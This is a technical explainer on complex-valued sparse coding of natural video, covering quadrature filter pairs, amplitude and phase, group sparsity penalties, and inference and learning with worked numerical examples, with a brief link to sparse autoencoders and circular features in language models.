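# Complex-valued sparse coding of natural movies, and its use as a model for circular features in language models

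## Sparse coding, filter pairs and the idea of phase

Sparse coding describes data, such as small patches of an image, as sums of a few elements from a large learned collection called a dictionary. Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed it in the 1990s as a model of the primary visual cortex, where the brain begins its detailed analysis of images. Complex-valued sparse coding is a later version for video. In *Learning Transformational Invariants from Natural Movies*, Cadieu and Olshausen give each element an amplitude, which represents how strongly a feature is present, and a phase, which represents where the feature is in its cycle.

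A moving edge shows why one number per element might be too few. Imagine a vertical edge that drifts right by one pixel per frame across a patch of video 16 pixels wide, and a dictionary with one element that depicts the edge at column 5 and another that depicts it at column 8. The first element alone describes the edge at column 5. At columns 6 and 7, the description needs some of each. At column 8, the first coefficient is zero and the second element alone describes the edge. A person watching sees one edge throughout, but the list of coefficients represents it with two entries, perhaps the 37th and the 112th, and nothing in the list relates them.

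### The model and its objective

Write I(x) for the brightness of the patch at pixel x. The model is

I(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ Aᵢ(x) + noise

Each Aᵢ is a dictionary element, a picture the same size as the patch, and the coefficient uᵢ is the weight of that picture in the sum. Dictionaries are often overcomplete, meaning they have more elements than the input has independent dimensions. Many different sums then reproduce the same patch equally well, so a further criterion is needed to choose among them.

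Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, made the choice with a cost on activity that is spread over many coefficients. They tried three forms of the cost and got similar results with all of them. The simplest is the absolute value, which Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland, in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images*, also use. With the noise level folded into the constant λ, the energy to minimise is

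E = ½ Σₓ [I(x) − Σᵢ uᵢ Aᵢ(x)]² + λ Σᵢ |uᵢ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. A larger λ gives fewer active elements but a worse reconstruction. If the coefficients follow a Laplacian distribution, which is sharply peaked at zero with heavy tails, and the noise is Gaussian, then minimising E finds the most probable coefficients for the patch.

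The effect of the penalty is easiest to see with one element. Multiplying the element by the patch, pixel by pixel, and adding up the products gives a number b. (Used this way, the element is a filter and b is its response.) If the element has unit length, the best coefficient is b − λ when b is larger than λ, and exactly zero when b is between −λ and λ. With λ = 0.3, a response of 0.8 gives a coefficient of 0.5, and a response of 0.2 gives a coefficient of zero.

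When several elements overlap, each element's response is first reduced by whatever the other active elements already account for. An element can therefore match the patch quite well and still have a coefficient of zero because another matches better. As Olshausen and Field (1997) point out in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, this means that the coefficients are not a linear function of the image, even though the reconstruction is a linear function of the coefficients.

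Learning alternates between two steps. The algorithm holds the dictionary fixed and finds the coefficients for a batch of patches, then holds those coefficients fixed and moves every element slightly down the gradient of E. It also has to control the length of the elements, because otherwise they could grow while the coefficients shrank, which would lower the penalty without improving the description.

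### Why natural images give Gabor-like filters

In the original experiment, Olshausen and Field started 192 elements at random values and trained them on 16×16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patch presentations, most of the elements had become small striped patterns. Each occupied one part of the patch, had one orientation and covered a limited band of spatial frequencies (a measure of how fine the stripes are). The closest standard formula is the Gabor filter, a sinusoidal wave multiplied by a bell-shaped Gaussian window, so the stripes fade away from the centre. Simple cells, a class of neuron in the primary visual cortex, respond to patterns of much the same shape.

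The stripes come from the edges in the photographs and were not put in by hand, as a comparison with principal component analysis (PCA) makes fairly clear. PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most, and on the same kind of patches it gives patterns that spread across the whole patch. Olshausen and Field note that it gives identical-looking patterns when the phase of each component wave in the images is randomised but its strength is kept. Randomising the phases destroys every edge, since an edge is a place where waves of many frequencies line up, but it doesn't change the covariances between pixels, which are all that PCA uses. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) likewise argues that, in colour data, finding structure in the heavy tails of a distribution requires a method that goes beyond covariance, such as sparse coding.

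A Gabor-like filter suits the sparsity penalty because its response is almost always close to zero and only rarely large, since most patches contain no edge at the filter's position and orientation. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) starts from the distribution of values instead of from a filter. It searches natural images for the projections whose values are least like a Gaussian distribution, and finds that these projections are localised.

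Sparsity can produce localised filters, but it is probably not the only way to get them. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, trained small networks to tell signals with short-range correlations from signals with long-range ones. Localised filters appeared without a sparsity penalty for some kinds of non-Gaussian data. Heavy tails alone were not enough, since their theory predicts no localisation for heavy-tailed elliptical distributions. The statistics of the images seem to account for much of the localisation that early accounts attributed to the training objective.

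The shapes of the learned elements also depend on the size of the dictionary. With 100 elements, about as many as the preprocessed patches had independent dimensions, Olshausen and colleagues got the familiar Gabor-like set, with an average of 20 active per patch. With ten times as many elements and only 1% of them active, the elements split into long ridges, round blobs and gratings. "Gabor-like" is therefore a fair description of small and moderate dictionaries, which are the ones relevant to what follows.

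### What a small movement does to the code

The drifting edge seems to illustrate a general problem. An edge can be at any position, but a dictionary has a finite number of elements, so an edge rarely matches one exactly. Chen, Paiton and Olshausen (2018), in *The Sparse Manifold Transform*, observe that sparse codes of video can vary a lot between frames that hardly differ. They expect some of this variation as features move from one element to another. But a learned dictionary has no particular order, so the changes can appear random to any later stage that lacks information about which elements are neighbours.

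In *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, Luther and Seung (2022) trained a dictionary of 784 elements on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. They then compared how much the sparse code changed, per unit of change in the image, under random noise, a slight elastic warp, and a small step towards a different image. The warp changed the code most, although it left the digit the same. In the hidden layer of a network trained to classify digits, the step towards another image instead had more effect than the warp.

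If two active elements of unit length have overlap c, their pixel-by-pixel product sums to c. When the image changes slightly in the direction of the first element minus the second, one coefficient rises and the other falls by the same amount. The code then changes by 1/√(1 − c) times as much as the image, which is 1.4 times as much for an overlap of 0.5 and 3.2 times for 0.9. If the two elements are slightly displaced copies of one stroke, their difference is roughly the change a small movement makes to the image. The formula holds for any dictionary in which both elements stay active, but I would not apply the sizes measured on digits to natural video, which is very different.

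### Two filters a quarter cycle apart

For a plain wave there is a way to describe every position with two fixed patterns. Let k set how quickly the wave repeats across the patch, and let φ say how far it has shifted. Then

cos(kx − φ) = cos φ · cos kx + sin φ · sin kx

The left side is the shifted wave. The right side is a weighted sum of two fixed waves, cos kx and sin kx, with weights that depend only on the shift. The two fixed waves have the same frequency and are a quarter of a cycle apart. Two filters with the same frequency, orientation and position form a quadrature pair if their phases differ by a quarter of a cycle.

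Take a wave that repeats every 12 pixels. A shift of one pixel is then a twelfth of a cycle, or 30°.

| Shift | Phase φ | Weight on cos kx | Weight on sin kx | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 pixel | 30° | 0.866 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 pixels | 60° | 0.5 | 0.866 | 1 |
| 3 pixels | 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 pixels | 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Each weight rises and falls as the wave moves, much like the coefficients of the two edge elements. Together the weights trace a circle. The angle advances by 30° for each pixel the wave moves, while the distance from the centre stays at 1.

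The ordinary sparsity penalty varies around this circle, even though the wave's strength stays the same. The penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the two weights, which is 1 at a shift of zero and 1.37 at a shift of one pixel.

The identity holds only locally for Gabor filters. Changing the two weights shifts the stripes inside the Gaussian window but doesn't move the window itself. A pair can therefore represent an edge as it moves a short distance, but a larger movement requires another pair.

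### Amplitude and phase

Call the two weights u and v. They are the coordinates of a point in a plane, and the same point has a length and an angle:

u = a cos φ, v = a sin φ, a = √(u² + v²)

The length a is the amplitude, and the angle φ is the phase. If u = 3 and v = 4, the amplitude is 5 and the phase is about 53°. Doubling the contrast of the image doubles u and v, which doubles the amplitude but does not change the phase. When the amplitude is zero, the phase is undefined.

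A complex number combines the two coordinates into one number, z = u + jv, where j is the square root of −1. It contains the same information as the pair (u, v), but the notation is popular because it makes rotation simple. Multiplying z by e^(jδ) adds δ to the phase and leaves the amplitude unchanged. For example, multiplying 3 + 4j by j rotates it a quarter turn to −4 + 3j. The amplitude is still 5, and the phase increases from about 53° to about 143°.

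Vision scientists were using such pairs well before anyone learned them from images. Complex cells, another class of neuron in the visual cortex, respond to a bar or edge of the right orientation largely regardless of its exact position. Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, built a model with this behaviour from two Gabor filters in quadrature. Their filters extend over time as well as space, which makes them selective for one direction of motion. As a grating drifts past, each filter's response alternates between positive and negative. The model squares the two responses and adds them, and because sin² + cos² = 1, the sum stays constant. The sum is also the same for a white-to-black edge as for a black-to-white one moving the same way. This sum, called the energy, is the square of the amplitude and doesn't include the phase, which specifies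 where the grating is in its cycle.

### From image patches to language models

At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector of numbers called an activation. To split activations into meaningful parts, researchers commonly use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a method that *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) traces back to Olshausen and Field. An encoder computes a few active latents, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) sets out one common training objective, which is again squared error plus a penalty on absolute values. The main difference from sparse coding is that a trained encoder produces the coefficients in one pass. In the standard form, each latent has a single decoder direction, which is awkward for weekdays because they run in a cycle and some language models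 appear to arrange them in a ring. A dictionary could represent the ring with one plane and the day with an angle in that plane. If it instead used a separate direction for each day, going from Monday to Tuesday would switch one latent off and another on, as with the edge at columns 5 and 8.

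## A dictionary element with an amplitude and a phase

For patches of video, Cadieu and Olshausen build dictionary elements that each span a plane. Each element is a pair of pictures that do the job of cos kx and sin kx in the plain-wave identity, except that the algorithm learns both pictures from movies instead of taking them from a formula. The model is

I(x,t) = Σᵢ aᵢ(t) [cos φᵢ(t) Aᵢᴿ(x) + sin φᵢ(t) Aᵢᴵ(x)] + noise

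I(x,t) is the brightness of pixel x in frame t, and the sum runs over M elements. Aᵢᴿ and Aᵢᴵ are the two pictures of element i, each the size of the patch. The amplitude aᵢ(t), which is never negative, gives the strength of the feature in frame t, and the phase φᵢ(t) sets how the two pictures are mixed. The noise is Gaussian, and its variance is small compared with that of the images.

The letters R and I stand for "real" and "imaginary". The pair forms one complex-valued picture, Aᵢ = Aᵢᴿ + jAᵢᴵ, and the amplitude and phase form one complex coefficient, zᵢ = aᵢe^(jφᵢ). Each term of the sum is the real part of zᵢ*Aᵢ, where the star reverses the sign of the imaginary part of zᵢ. Multiplying (a cos φ − ja sin φ) by (Aᴿ + jAᴵ) and keeping the real terms gives a cos φ Aᴿ + a sin φ Aᴵ, as above; without the star, the sine term would be subtracted.

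The pictures do not change over time, so every change from one frame to the next must come from the amplitudes and phases.

With uᵢ = aᵢ cos φᵢ and vᵢ = aᵢ sin φᵢ, the same model becomes

I(x,t) = Σᵢ [uᵢ(t) Aᵢᴿ(x) + vᵢ(t) Aᵢᴵ(x)] + noise

This is the equation of ordinary sparse coding with 2M real elements, as Olshausen and colleagues point out. A dictionary of 400 two-dimensional elements can produce the same patches as one with 800 ordinary elements. The model differs from ordinary sparse coding because u and v share one amplitude, and the costs in the objective apply to this amplitude rather than to u and v separately.

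### Two regularities behind the design

Ordinary sparse coding assumes that the coefficients are statistically independent. Cadieu and Olshausen note that strong dependencies remain even after learning, most clearly in pairs of neighbouring elements. Christoph Zetzsche and co-workers had already described the pattern for pairs of Gabor filters in quadrature. Each image patch gives two responses, which can be plotted as a point (u, v). If the responses were independent and Laplacian, with a density proportional to e^(−|u|−|v|), the contours of the cloud of points would be diamonds, and most of the extreme points would lie near the axes. For natural images the contours are roughly circles, but the cloud still has a dense centre and long tails.

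The points (2, 0) and (1.41, 1.41) are equally far from the centre, so they are equally likely under a circular distribution, but under the independent Laplacian the second is less than half as likely as the first. A circular distribution can have independent coordinates only if it is Gaussian. The heavy tails rule out a Gaussian, so the two responses depend on each other, and when one is far from zero, the other is more likely to be far from zero too.

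Zetzsche, Krieger and Wegmann (1999) conclude in *The Atoms of Vision* that a bank of linear filters is a suboptimal way to exploit the redundancy of natural images. The density separates into a part for distance and a part for direction, so a code in polar coordinates is more efficient. They also tested how well people tell simple Gabor patches apart, and report that the results fit a polar organisation of early vision.

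However, the circular distribution comes from averaging over many places. *The local low-dimensionality* (2014) pools the responses of two orthogonal oriented filters over a whole image and finds the circular, heavy-tailed shape. Within a small region, the responses are closer to Gaussian, with a covariance that changes gradually across the image. Where the image has a clear orientation, the two responses are highly correlated. A circular prior may therefore be about right for a patch drawn at random, but it ignores any information that the surroundings provide about that patch.

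The other regularity is in how a coefficient changes over the course of a movie. Hyvärinen, Hurri and Väyrynen found brief episodes of activity, which they called bubbles. Cadieu and Olshausen describe the coefficient as the product of a smooth envelope and a variable that changes quickly. The formula u = a cos φ has this form, with the amplitude a as the envelope and cos φ as the fast variable.

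A feature might fade in and out over six frames, with amplitudes 0.2, 0.6, 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.2, while it moves a quarter of a cycle per frame. The first coordinate u is then 0.2, 0, −1, 0, 0.6, 0, and the second coordinate v is 0, 0.6, 0, −1, 0, 0.2. Each sequence looks erratic by itself, but the length √(u²+v²) recovers the smooth rise and fall, and the angle advances steadily by 90° per frame.

### The costs on amplitude, and the free phase

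Both regularities go into the energy that the algorithm minimises. In the version that Olshausen and colleagues published in 2009, it is

E = Σₓ,ₜ [I(x,t) − reconstruction]² + Σᵢ,ₜ { λₛ aᵢ(t) + λₜ [aᵢ(t) − aᵢ(t−1)]² }

The earlier paper has the same terms but sets λₜ to 1 and divides the squared error by the noise variance. The term λₛa makes most amplitudes zero or small. Cadieu and Olshausen tried other heavy-tailed priors in its place and got similar results.

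The last term keeps amplitudes steady over time. Because it squares each change, a sudden change adds more to the energy than a gradual one. An amplitude that jumps from 0 to 1 between two frames adds λₜ. Climbing to 1 in four steps of 0.25 adds 4 × 0.0625 λₜ, a quarter as much.

Neither cost contains the phase. In terms of probability, every angle is equally likely in every frame, whatever it was in the frame before. Olshausen and colleagues write that the phases "will spin as needed" to match the changing image while the amplitudes stay sparse and steady. (A second layer of the model does put a prior on how phases change, but it comes into play only after the first layer has learned its pictures.)

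The smoothness penalty applies to the amplitude, so it is zero when the 12-pixel wave described earlier advances by 30° per frame at constant amplitude. A squared penalty on the changes in u and v would instead be 2 − 2 cos 30°, or 0.27, for every frame of that motion, and it would grow with speed. It would therefore favour still images over moving ones, while the amplitude penalty favours only features that persist.

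### A sparsity penalty on pairs

In terms of the two coordinates, the sparsity cost is

λa = λ√(u² + v²)

Statisticians call this a group penalty. The lasso is least squares with a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients, which is the sparse coding objective with the dictionary held fixed. The group lasso divides the coefficients into groups and penalises the length of each group. *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso* (2010) also multiplies each length by a factor that depends on the group's size. Here every group is a pair, so the factor is constant and can be absorbed into λ. The penalty sets whole groups to zero but produces no sparsity within a group, so when a two-dimensional element is active, both of its coordinates are usually nonzero.

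The table compares this penalty with a separate penalty on each coordinate. The two pictures are orthonormal, meaning each has unit length and their overlap is zero. The point (u, v) moves around a circle of radius 1, and λ is 1.

| Phase | u | v | Joint penalty, √(u²+v²) | Separate penalty, sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 15° | 0.966 | 0.259 | 1 | 1.225 |
| 30° | 0.866 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.366 |
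| 45° | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 | 1.414 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The separate penalty on the same feature is up to 41% larger at some phases than at others. Adding a third picture at 45° to the dictionary lowers the penalty to 1 at that phase and keeps it at or below about 1.08 between 0° and 90°. The joint penalty is already 1 at every phase, so an extra picture in the same plane does not lower it.

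The separate penalty also distorts the phase. Suppose λ is 0.3, the squared error has the factor ½ used earlier, and the two pictures have responses of 0.6 and 0.2 to a patch, which correspond to a phase of about 18°. The separate penalty subtracts 0.3 from the first response and sets the second to zero, so the phase becomes 0°. The joint penalty subtracts 0.3 from the vector's length, which is 0.632, without changing its direction. The coordinates become 0.315 and 0.105, and the phase stays at about 18°.

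The effect is worse for a weaker feature. Suppose the length of the response stays at 0.4 as the feature moves. At a phase of 0°, the separate penalty leaves a coefficient of 0.1. At 45°, both responses are 0.28, which is below the threshold, so the feature disappears from the code. It disappears and returns four times in each cycle, although its strength is constant. With the joint penalty, its amplitude stays at 0.1 throughout.

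Engineers who work with complex-valued measurements, such as radar and magnetic resonance signals, face the same choice. Maleki, Anitori and colleagues (2011), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Complex LASSO via Complex Approximate Message Passing (CAMP)*, treat a sparse complex signal as a case of group sparsity with groups of size two. They calculate how many nonzero entries a signal can have before each penalty fails to recover it exactly from noise-free measurements. When measurements are very scarce, the joint penalty allows twice as many as the separate one. This is the best case, because the analysis assumes that the real and imaginary parts are always zero or nonzero together, and that the measurement matrix is random and known. A learned dictionary of overlapping pictures meets neither condition exactly, so the factor of two shouldn't carry over.

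Deb, Kuceyeski and Basu (2024), in *Regularized Estimation of Sparse Spectral Precision Matrices*, found an effect in the same direction in a different problem, estimating the dependencies among many time series at a given frequency. In their simulations, a joint penalty on real and imaginary parts gave more accurate estimates than separate penalties.

### What the objective does not determine

Turning the two pictures within their plane changes neither the images that the element can produce nor the energy. Replace the pair by

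cos θ Aᴿ − sin θ Aᴵ and sin θ Aᴿ + cos θ Aᴵ

and add θ to every phase. The reconstruction is identical in every frame, and so are the amplitudes. With θ = 90°, for example, the new real part is −Aᴵ and the new imaginary part is Aᴿ. Choosing the zero of phase and choosing how the pair sits in its plane are thus one and the same choice, and the objective has no preference. Where training ends up depends on the random starting values. Ordinary sparse coding doesn't have this freedom, because the separate penalty changes when the pictures turn.

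The direction in which the phase turns is also arbitrary. Reversing the sign of Aᴵ and of every φ leaves the reconstruction unchanged. One element's phase may therefore increase when an edge moves right, while its neighbour's decreases.

Suppose two training runs on the same movies learn the same plane. In one run, an edge has a phase of 20° in one frame and 50° in the next. In the other run, the same two frames might give 110° and 140°, or −20° and −50°. A phase of 20° therefore can't be interpreted without looking at the pictures. The phase shift is 30° in size in every run, but its sign depends on which direction of rotation the element happened to learn.

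### Circles and ellipses

So far the two pictures have been orthonormal, but the model does not require this. Cadieu and Olshausen rescale each element to unit length after every update, which does not force its two pictures to be orthogonal.

In the engineering problems, the data are complex, so a complex coefficient multiplies a complex column, and both the real and imaginary parts of the product must match the data. In real numbers, the two columns for u and v are Aᴿ stacked on Aᴵ, and −Aᴵ stacked on Aᴿ. They always have the same length, and they are always orthogonal because the two terms in their inner product cancel. Deb and colleagues use this to get a fast closed-form update, which a group penalty does not allow in general. An image is real, so Cadieu and Olshausen keep only the real part of the product, and orthogonality is no longer guaranteed.

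Hold the amplitude at a and let the phase run through a full turn. If both pictures have unit length and overlap c, the squared length of the element's contribution to the image is

a²(1 + c sin 2φ)

If c = 0, the length of the contribution stays constant as the phase changes, and the contribution traces a circle in the space of images. Otherwise it traces an ellipse. For c = 0.5 and a = 1, the length is 1.22 at a phase of 45° and 0.71 at 135°, so the contrast of the feature differs by a factor of 1.7 even though the amplitude is the same.

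The two pictures trace a circle only if they are orthogonal and have equal lengths. Orthogonality alone isn't enough, because turning the pair in this example by 45° gives an orthogonal pair with lengths of 1.22 and 0.71 that traces the same ellipse.

The penalty on amplitude change discourages elongated ellipses. If a feature moves at constant contrast and the element traces the ellipse just described, the element's amplitude has to vary between 0.82 and 1.41 to compensate, and every change adds to the energy. An element that traces a circle avoids this penalty. The pairs that Cadieu and Olshausen's algorithm learned from movies were roughly in quadrature, though the objective doesn't directly require this.

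### Subspaces and uneven phases

Independent subspace analysis, which Hyvärinen and Hoyer applied to natural images in 2000, also groups filters and uses the length of each group's response vector. It is a form of independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for a linear transform whose outputs are as independent as possible. Sparse coding reduces to ICA when there is no noise and the dictionary has no more elements than the patch has pixels. In subspace analysis, the independence holds only between groups. A group can have more than two filters, and then a single angle no longer specifies the direction within it. Cadieu and Olshausen say that their first layer shares many properties with this method. Their model adds an explicit phase, reconstructs the image from it, and penalizes changes over time.

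Laparra, Gutmann and colleagues (2011), in *Complex-valued independent component analysis of natural images*, reached pairs by another route. They applied a complex-valued form of ICA to the Fourier coefficients of 16×16-pixel patches of still photographs, and obtained two-dimensional groups without having to specify them. They then checked the assumption that all phases are equally likely. For many of the learned filters it was false. The histograms of phase had two peaks, half a turn apart, and a better fit was

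p(φ) = e^(k cos 2(φ − μ)) / (2π I₀(k))

where μ is the position of one peak, k sets how pronounced the peaks are, and I₀(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. With k = 0 all phases are equally likely. With k = 0.5 a phase at a peak is 2.7 times as likely as one midway between the peaks. A half turn reverses the sign of both coordinates, so the two peaks correspond to one pattern and its negative, with light and dark exchanged.

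When Laparra and colleagues included this distribution in the objective, the filters became longer and covered more of the patch. Setting μ to zero loses no generality, because rotating the pair in its plane can bring the peaks to 0° and 180°. The uneven prior removes most of the rotational freedom described above, because when k is above zero, any rotation other than a half turn changes the objective.

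Their finding is hard to reconcile with a circular distribution, and it suggests that the free phase is an approximation, at least for some filters on still images. The approximation may be worth keeping for video. A prior with peaks would penalize a steadily moving edge more at some positions than at others, by up to 2k, and the joint penalty removes this defect.

The prior also treats different elements as independent, and Cadieu and Olshausen acknowledge that it falls well short of the full joint distribution. In *Probabilistic Models of Phase Variables for Visual Representation and Neural Dynamics*, Cadieu later studied how the phases of different filters relate in natural images. Relationships between pairs of filters could not explain the long alignments of phase along continuous edges, so Cadieu added latent variables to capture them.

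### Transformations other than movement

The equation does not require Aᴵ to be a displaced copy of Aᴿ. In their 2009 paper, Olshausen and colleagues write that a phase shift "need not correspond to a literal shift in the image domain" and can represent any transformation that may occur between features.

A rotating pinwheel is a simple example. In the first picture, the brightness at angle α around the centre is cos 3α, which gives three bright arms and three dark ones. In the second picture, it is sin 3α. Turning the first picture by 30° changes its brightness to cos(3α − 90°), which equals sin 3α, so it becomes the second picture. The phase advances three times as fast as the pinwheel turns, so both the phase and the pattern return to their starting points after a turn of 120°.

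*A model of V1 complex cells based on factorizing amplitude and phase* (Chuang and Olshausen, 2025) adapts the complex-valued model and represents local deformations of an image as coordinated phase shifts in many elements. *Predictive and Invariant Representations via Motion and Form Factorization in Natural Scenes* (Yun, 2025) describes a related model of natural video that multiplies separate variables for form and motion.

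The remark in the 2009 paper is broader than what a single element can do, because every intermediate state must be a weighted sum of the same two pictures. For a pinwheel, or for stripes that move by less than a cycle, the weighted sum gives the correct intermediate state. But if Aᴿ shows an edge at column 3 and Aᴵ shows the same edge at column 13, a phase of 45° produces two fainter edges at columns 3 and 13 instead of one edge at column 8. A full cycle of the phase also passes through the negative of each picture, since a phase of 180° gives −Aᴿ. A transformation therefore fits one element well only if its successive states lie close to all or part of an ellipse centred on zero.

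## Inferring amplitudes and phases, and learning the dictionary

The energy ranks every possible set of amplitudes and phases for a clip of video, but no formula gives the best set directly. Cadieu and Olshausen search for it by gradient descent, which makes many small changes that each lower the energy. For the first layer, the procedure is:

1. Filter the movies and cut them into small patches that run over many frames.
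2. Hold the dictionary fixed and adjust the amplitudes and phases until the energy stops falling. The smoothness penalty links neighbouring frames, so all the frames of a clip are solved together.
3. Hold the amplitudes and phases fixed and change each picture slightly to reduce the remaining error.
4. Rescale every element to unit length and go back to step 2.

### Preparing the movies

The training data were nature films from Hans van Hateren's collection, mostly of animals in grassland along rivers and streams. The motion in them includes animals walking, the camera panning, the background sliding past as the camera follows an animal, and near objects covering and uncovering far ones. Cadieu and Olshausen used 20×20-pixel patches and 400 two-dimensional elements with random starting values.

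Before training, they low-pass filtered and whitened each frame. Low-pass filtering removes the finest detail, where digital images contain artefacts, as Olshausen and colleagues explain. In natural images, power falls with the square of spatial frequency, so a wave that repeats every 16 pixels typically has 16 times the power of one that repeats every 4 pixels. Without whitening, the squared error would depend almost entirely on the coarse waves. Whitening multiplies the height of each wave by its frequency, which gives coarse and fine waves roughly equal power.

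In *Subspace Locally Competitive Algorithms*, Paiton, Shepard and colleagues (2020) preprocess still photographs by taking the logarithm of the pixel values and multiplying the image's Fourier transform by a ramp that rises with frequency. They also apply a low-pass filter that starts at 0.7 times the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent, a wavelength of about three pixels. This kind of filtering leaves fewer independent dimensions than pixels, about 100 for the 256-pixel still-image patches described earlier.

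Cadieu and Olshausen did not whiten over time, because the model is supposed to learn the temporal structure itself. Whitening over time would strengthen fast changes relative to slow ones, weakening the persistence that the smoothness penalty depends on.

### How the residual changes amplitude and phase

The residual r(x,t) is the patch minus its current reconstruction. The energy is the one given earlier, with a factor of ½ on the squared error.

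Take one element and drop its index. At its current phase it adds a times the picture P to the reconstruction, and a quarter turn further on it would add a times the picture Q:

P = cos φ Aᴿ + sin φ Aᴵ

Q = −sin φ Aᴿ + cos φ Aᴵ

A small increase in the amplitude adds a little of P to the reconstruction. A small increase in the phase adds a little of aQ, because the derivative of cos φ is −sin φ and the derivative of sin φ is cos φ. The chain rule then gives the changes that lower the energy fastest:

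Δa(t) ∝ Σₓ r P − λₛ − 2λₜ [a(t) − a(t−1)] − 2λₜ [a(t) − a(t+1)]

Δφ(t) ∝ a(t) Σₓ r Q

The sum Σ r P measures how much of the current picture remains in the residual. Apart from the effect of neighbouring frames, the amplitude grows when this sum is larger than λₛ and shrinks when it is smaller. The sum Σ r Q measures how much the residual resembles the picture a quarter turn ahead. The phase advances when this sum is positive, goes back when it is negative, and stops changing when it is zero.

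Cadieu and Olshausen express both sums with one complex number,

b = e^(−jφ) Σₓ A r

whose real part is Σ r P and whose imaginary part is Σ r Q. They also divide by the noise variance, which only changes the balance between the error and the penalties. Their printed rule for the amplitude has a single smoothness term, written with the previous frame. But each amplitude appears in two of the squared changes in their energy, so its gradient needs the term for the next frame too.

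### One step by hand

Consider a patch of four pixels in a row and an element made of these two pictures:

Aᴿ = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5)

Aᴵ = (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5)

Each has unit length, and their overlap is zero. The second is the first shifted right by one pixel, a quarter of the four-pixel cycle, with the last pixel wrapping round to the front. The input is I = (0, 0.8, 0.2, −0.6), and λₛ is 0.2. There is no smoothness term because there is only one frame.

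Start with an amplitude of 0.5 and a phase of 0°. The reconstruction is 0.5 Aᴿ, or (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25), and the residual is (−0.25, 0.55, 0.45, −0.35). At a phase of zero, P is Aᴿ and Q is Aᴵ, so

Σ r P = 0.5 × (−0.25 + 0.55 − 0.45 + 0.35) = 0.1

Σ r Q = 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.55 + 0.45 + 0.35) = 0.8

The amplitude's direction of change is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, and the phase's is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. With a step size of 0.5, the amplitude falls to 0.45 and the phase advances by 0.2 radians, or about 11.5°. Repeating the calculation gives:

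| Step | Amplitude | Phase | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0° | 0.445 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 11.5° | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.498 | 20.0° | 0.326 |
| 5 | 0.693 | 40.5° | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 51.9° | 0.200 |
| Limit | 0.800 | 53.1° | 0.200 |

The amplitude falls at first because the picture at 0° only partly matches the input, then rises as the phase improves. The filter responses to the input are 0.6 and 0.8, which form a vector of length 1 at an angle of 53.1°. The final phase equals that angle, and the final amplitude equals the vector's length minus λₛ.

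### Adding a second frame

Suppose the feature fades, so that the response vector has length 1 in the first frame and 0.4 in the second. Without the smoothness term, the amplitudes are 0.8 and 0.2. With λₜ = 0.5, setting both amplitude gradients to zero gives

0.8 − a₁ + (a₂ − a₁) = 0

0.2 − a₂ + (a₁ − a₂) = 0

and the solution is a₁ = 0.6 and a₂ = 0.4. The total is still 1, but the drop between the frames is 0.2 instead of 0.6.

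Without the next-frame term, the first amplitude stays at 0.8 and the second settles at 0.5. Excluding the contribution of any part of the patch that the pair cannot represent, these amplitudes give an energy of 0.33, compared with 0.30 at the true minimum and 0.42 for the amplitudes found without smoothing.

### Updating the pictures

Once the coefficients have settled, the change in each element is the residual multiplied by the coefficient, summed over frames:

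ΔA(x) ∝ Σₜ r(x,t) z(t)

For the two pictures separately, this is

ΔAᴿ(x) ∝ Σₜ r(x,t) a(t) cos φ(t)

ΔAᴵ(x) ∝ Σₜ r(x,t) a(t) sin φ(t)

Each learning step therefore adds a small multiple of the reconstruction error to each picture, in proportion to how much that picture contributed to the reconstruction. Only Aᴿ changes in a frame where the phase is 0°, and only Aᴵ changes where it is 90°.

In the four-pixel example, the final coordinates are u = 0.48 and v = 0.64, and the residual is (0.08, 0.24, 0.12, −0.04). Part of this residual is there only because the sparsity penalty reduced the amplitude from 1 to 0.8. The rest is a uniform brightness of 0.1, which the pair cannot produce at any phase. With a learning rate of 0.1, the pictures become

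Aᴿ = (0.504, 0.512, −0.494, −0.502)

Aᴵ = (−0.495, 0.515, 0.508, −0.503)

Both now contain a little uniform brightness, so they fit this input better. They are also slightly too long, at 1.006 and 1.010, so the algorithm rescales them.

The two pictures have also acquired an overlap of about 0.016, which rescaling does not remove. The shrinkage part of the residual changes their overlap in proportion to cos φ sin φ, which is positive at 53° and negative at 143°. These changes cancel if the feature drifts steadily through whole cycles, but they can add up if some phases are more common than others.

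Other versions of the model control the overlap directly. *Sparse, complex-valued representations of natural sounds* (Młynarski, 2013) applies Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation to each pair after every learning step, subtracting from one picture whatever it shares with the other. Paiton and colleagues instead add a penalty on overlaps within a group, partly to keep its pictures from becoming identical.

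### Where the search can fail

The phase update contains the factor a, so it is zero when the amplitude is zero. An element with zero amplitude therefore keeps its current phase, and if that phase is badly wrong, its amplitude cannot grow either. In the example above, the amplitude can grow from zero only if the cosine of the phase error is larger than 0.2, that is, if the error is below about 78°. A random starting phase falls outside this range 56% of the time, and the element then stays off even though the feature is present at full strength.

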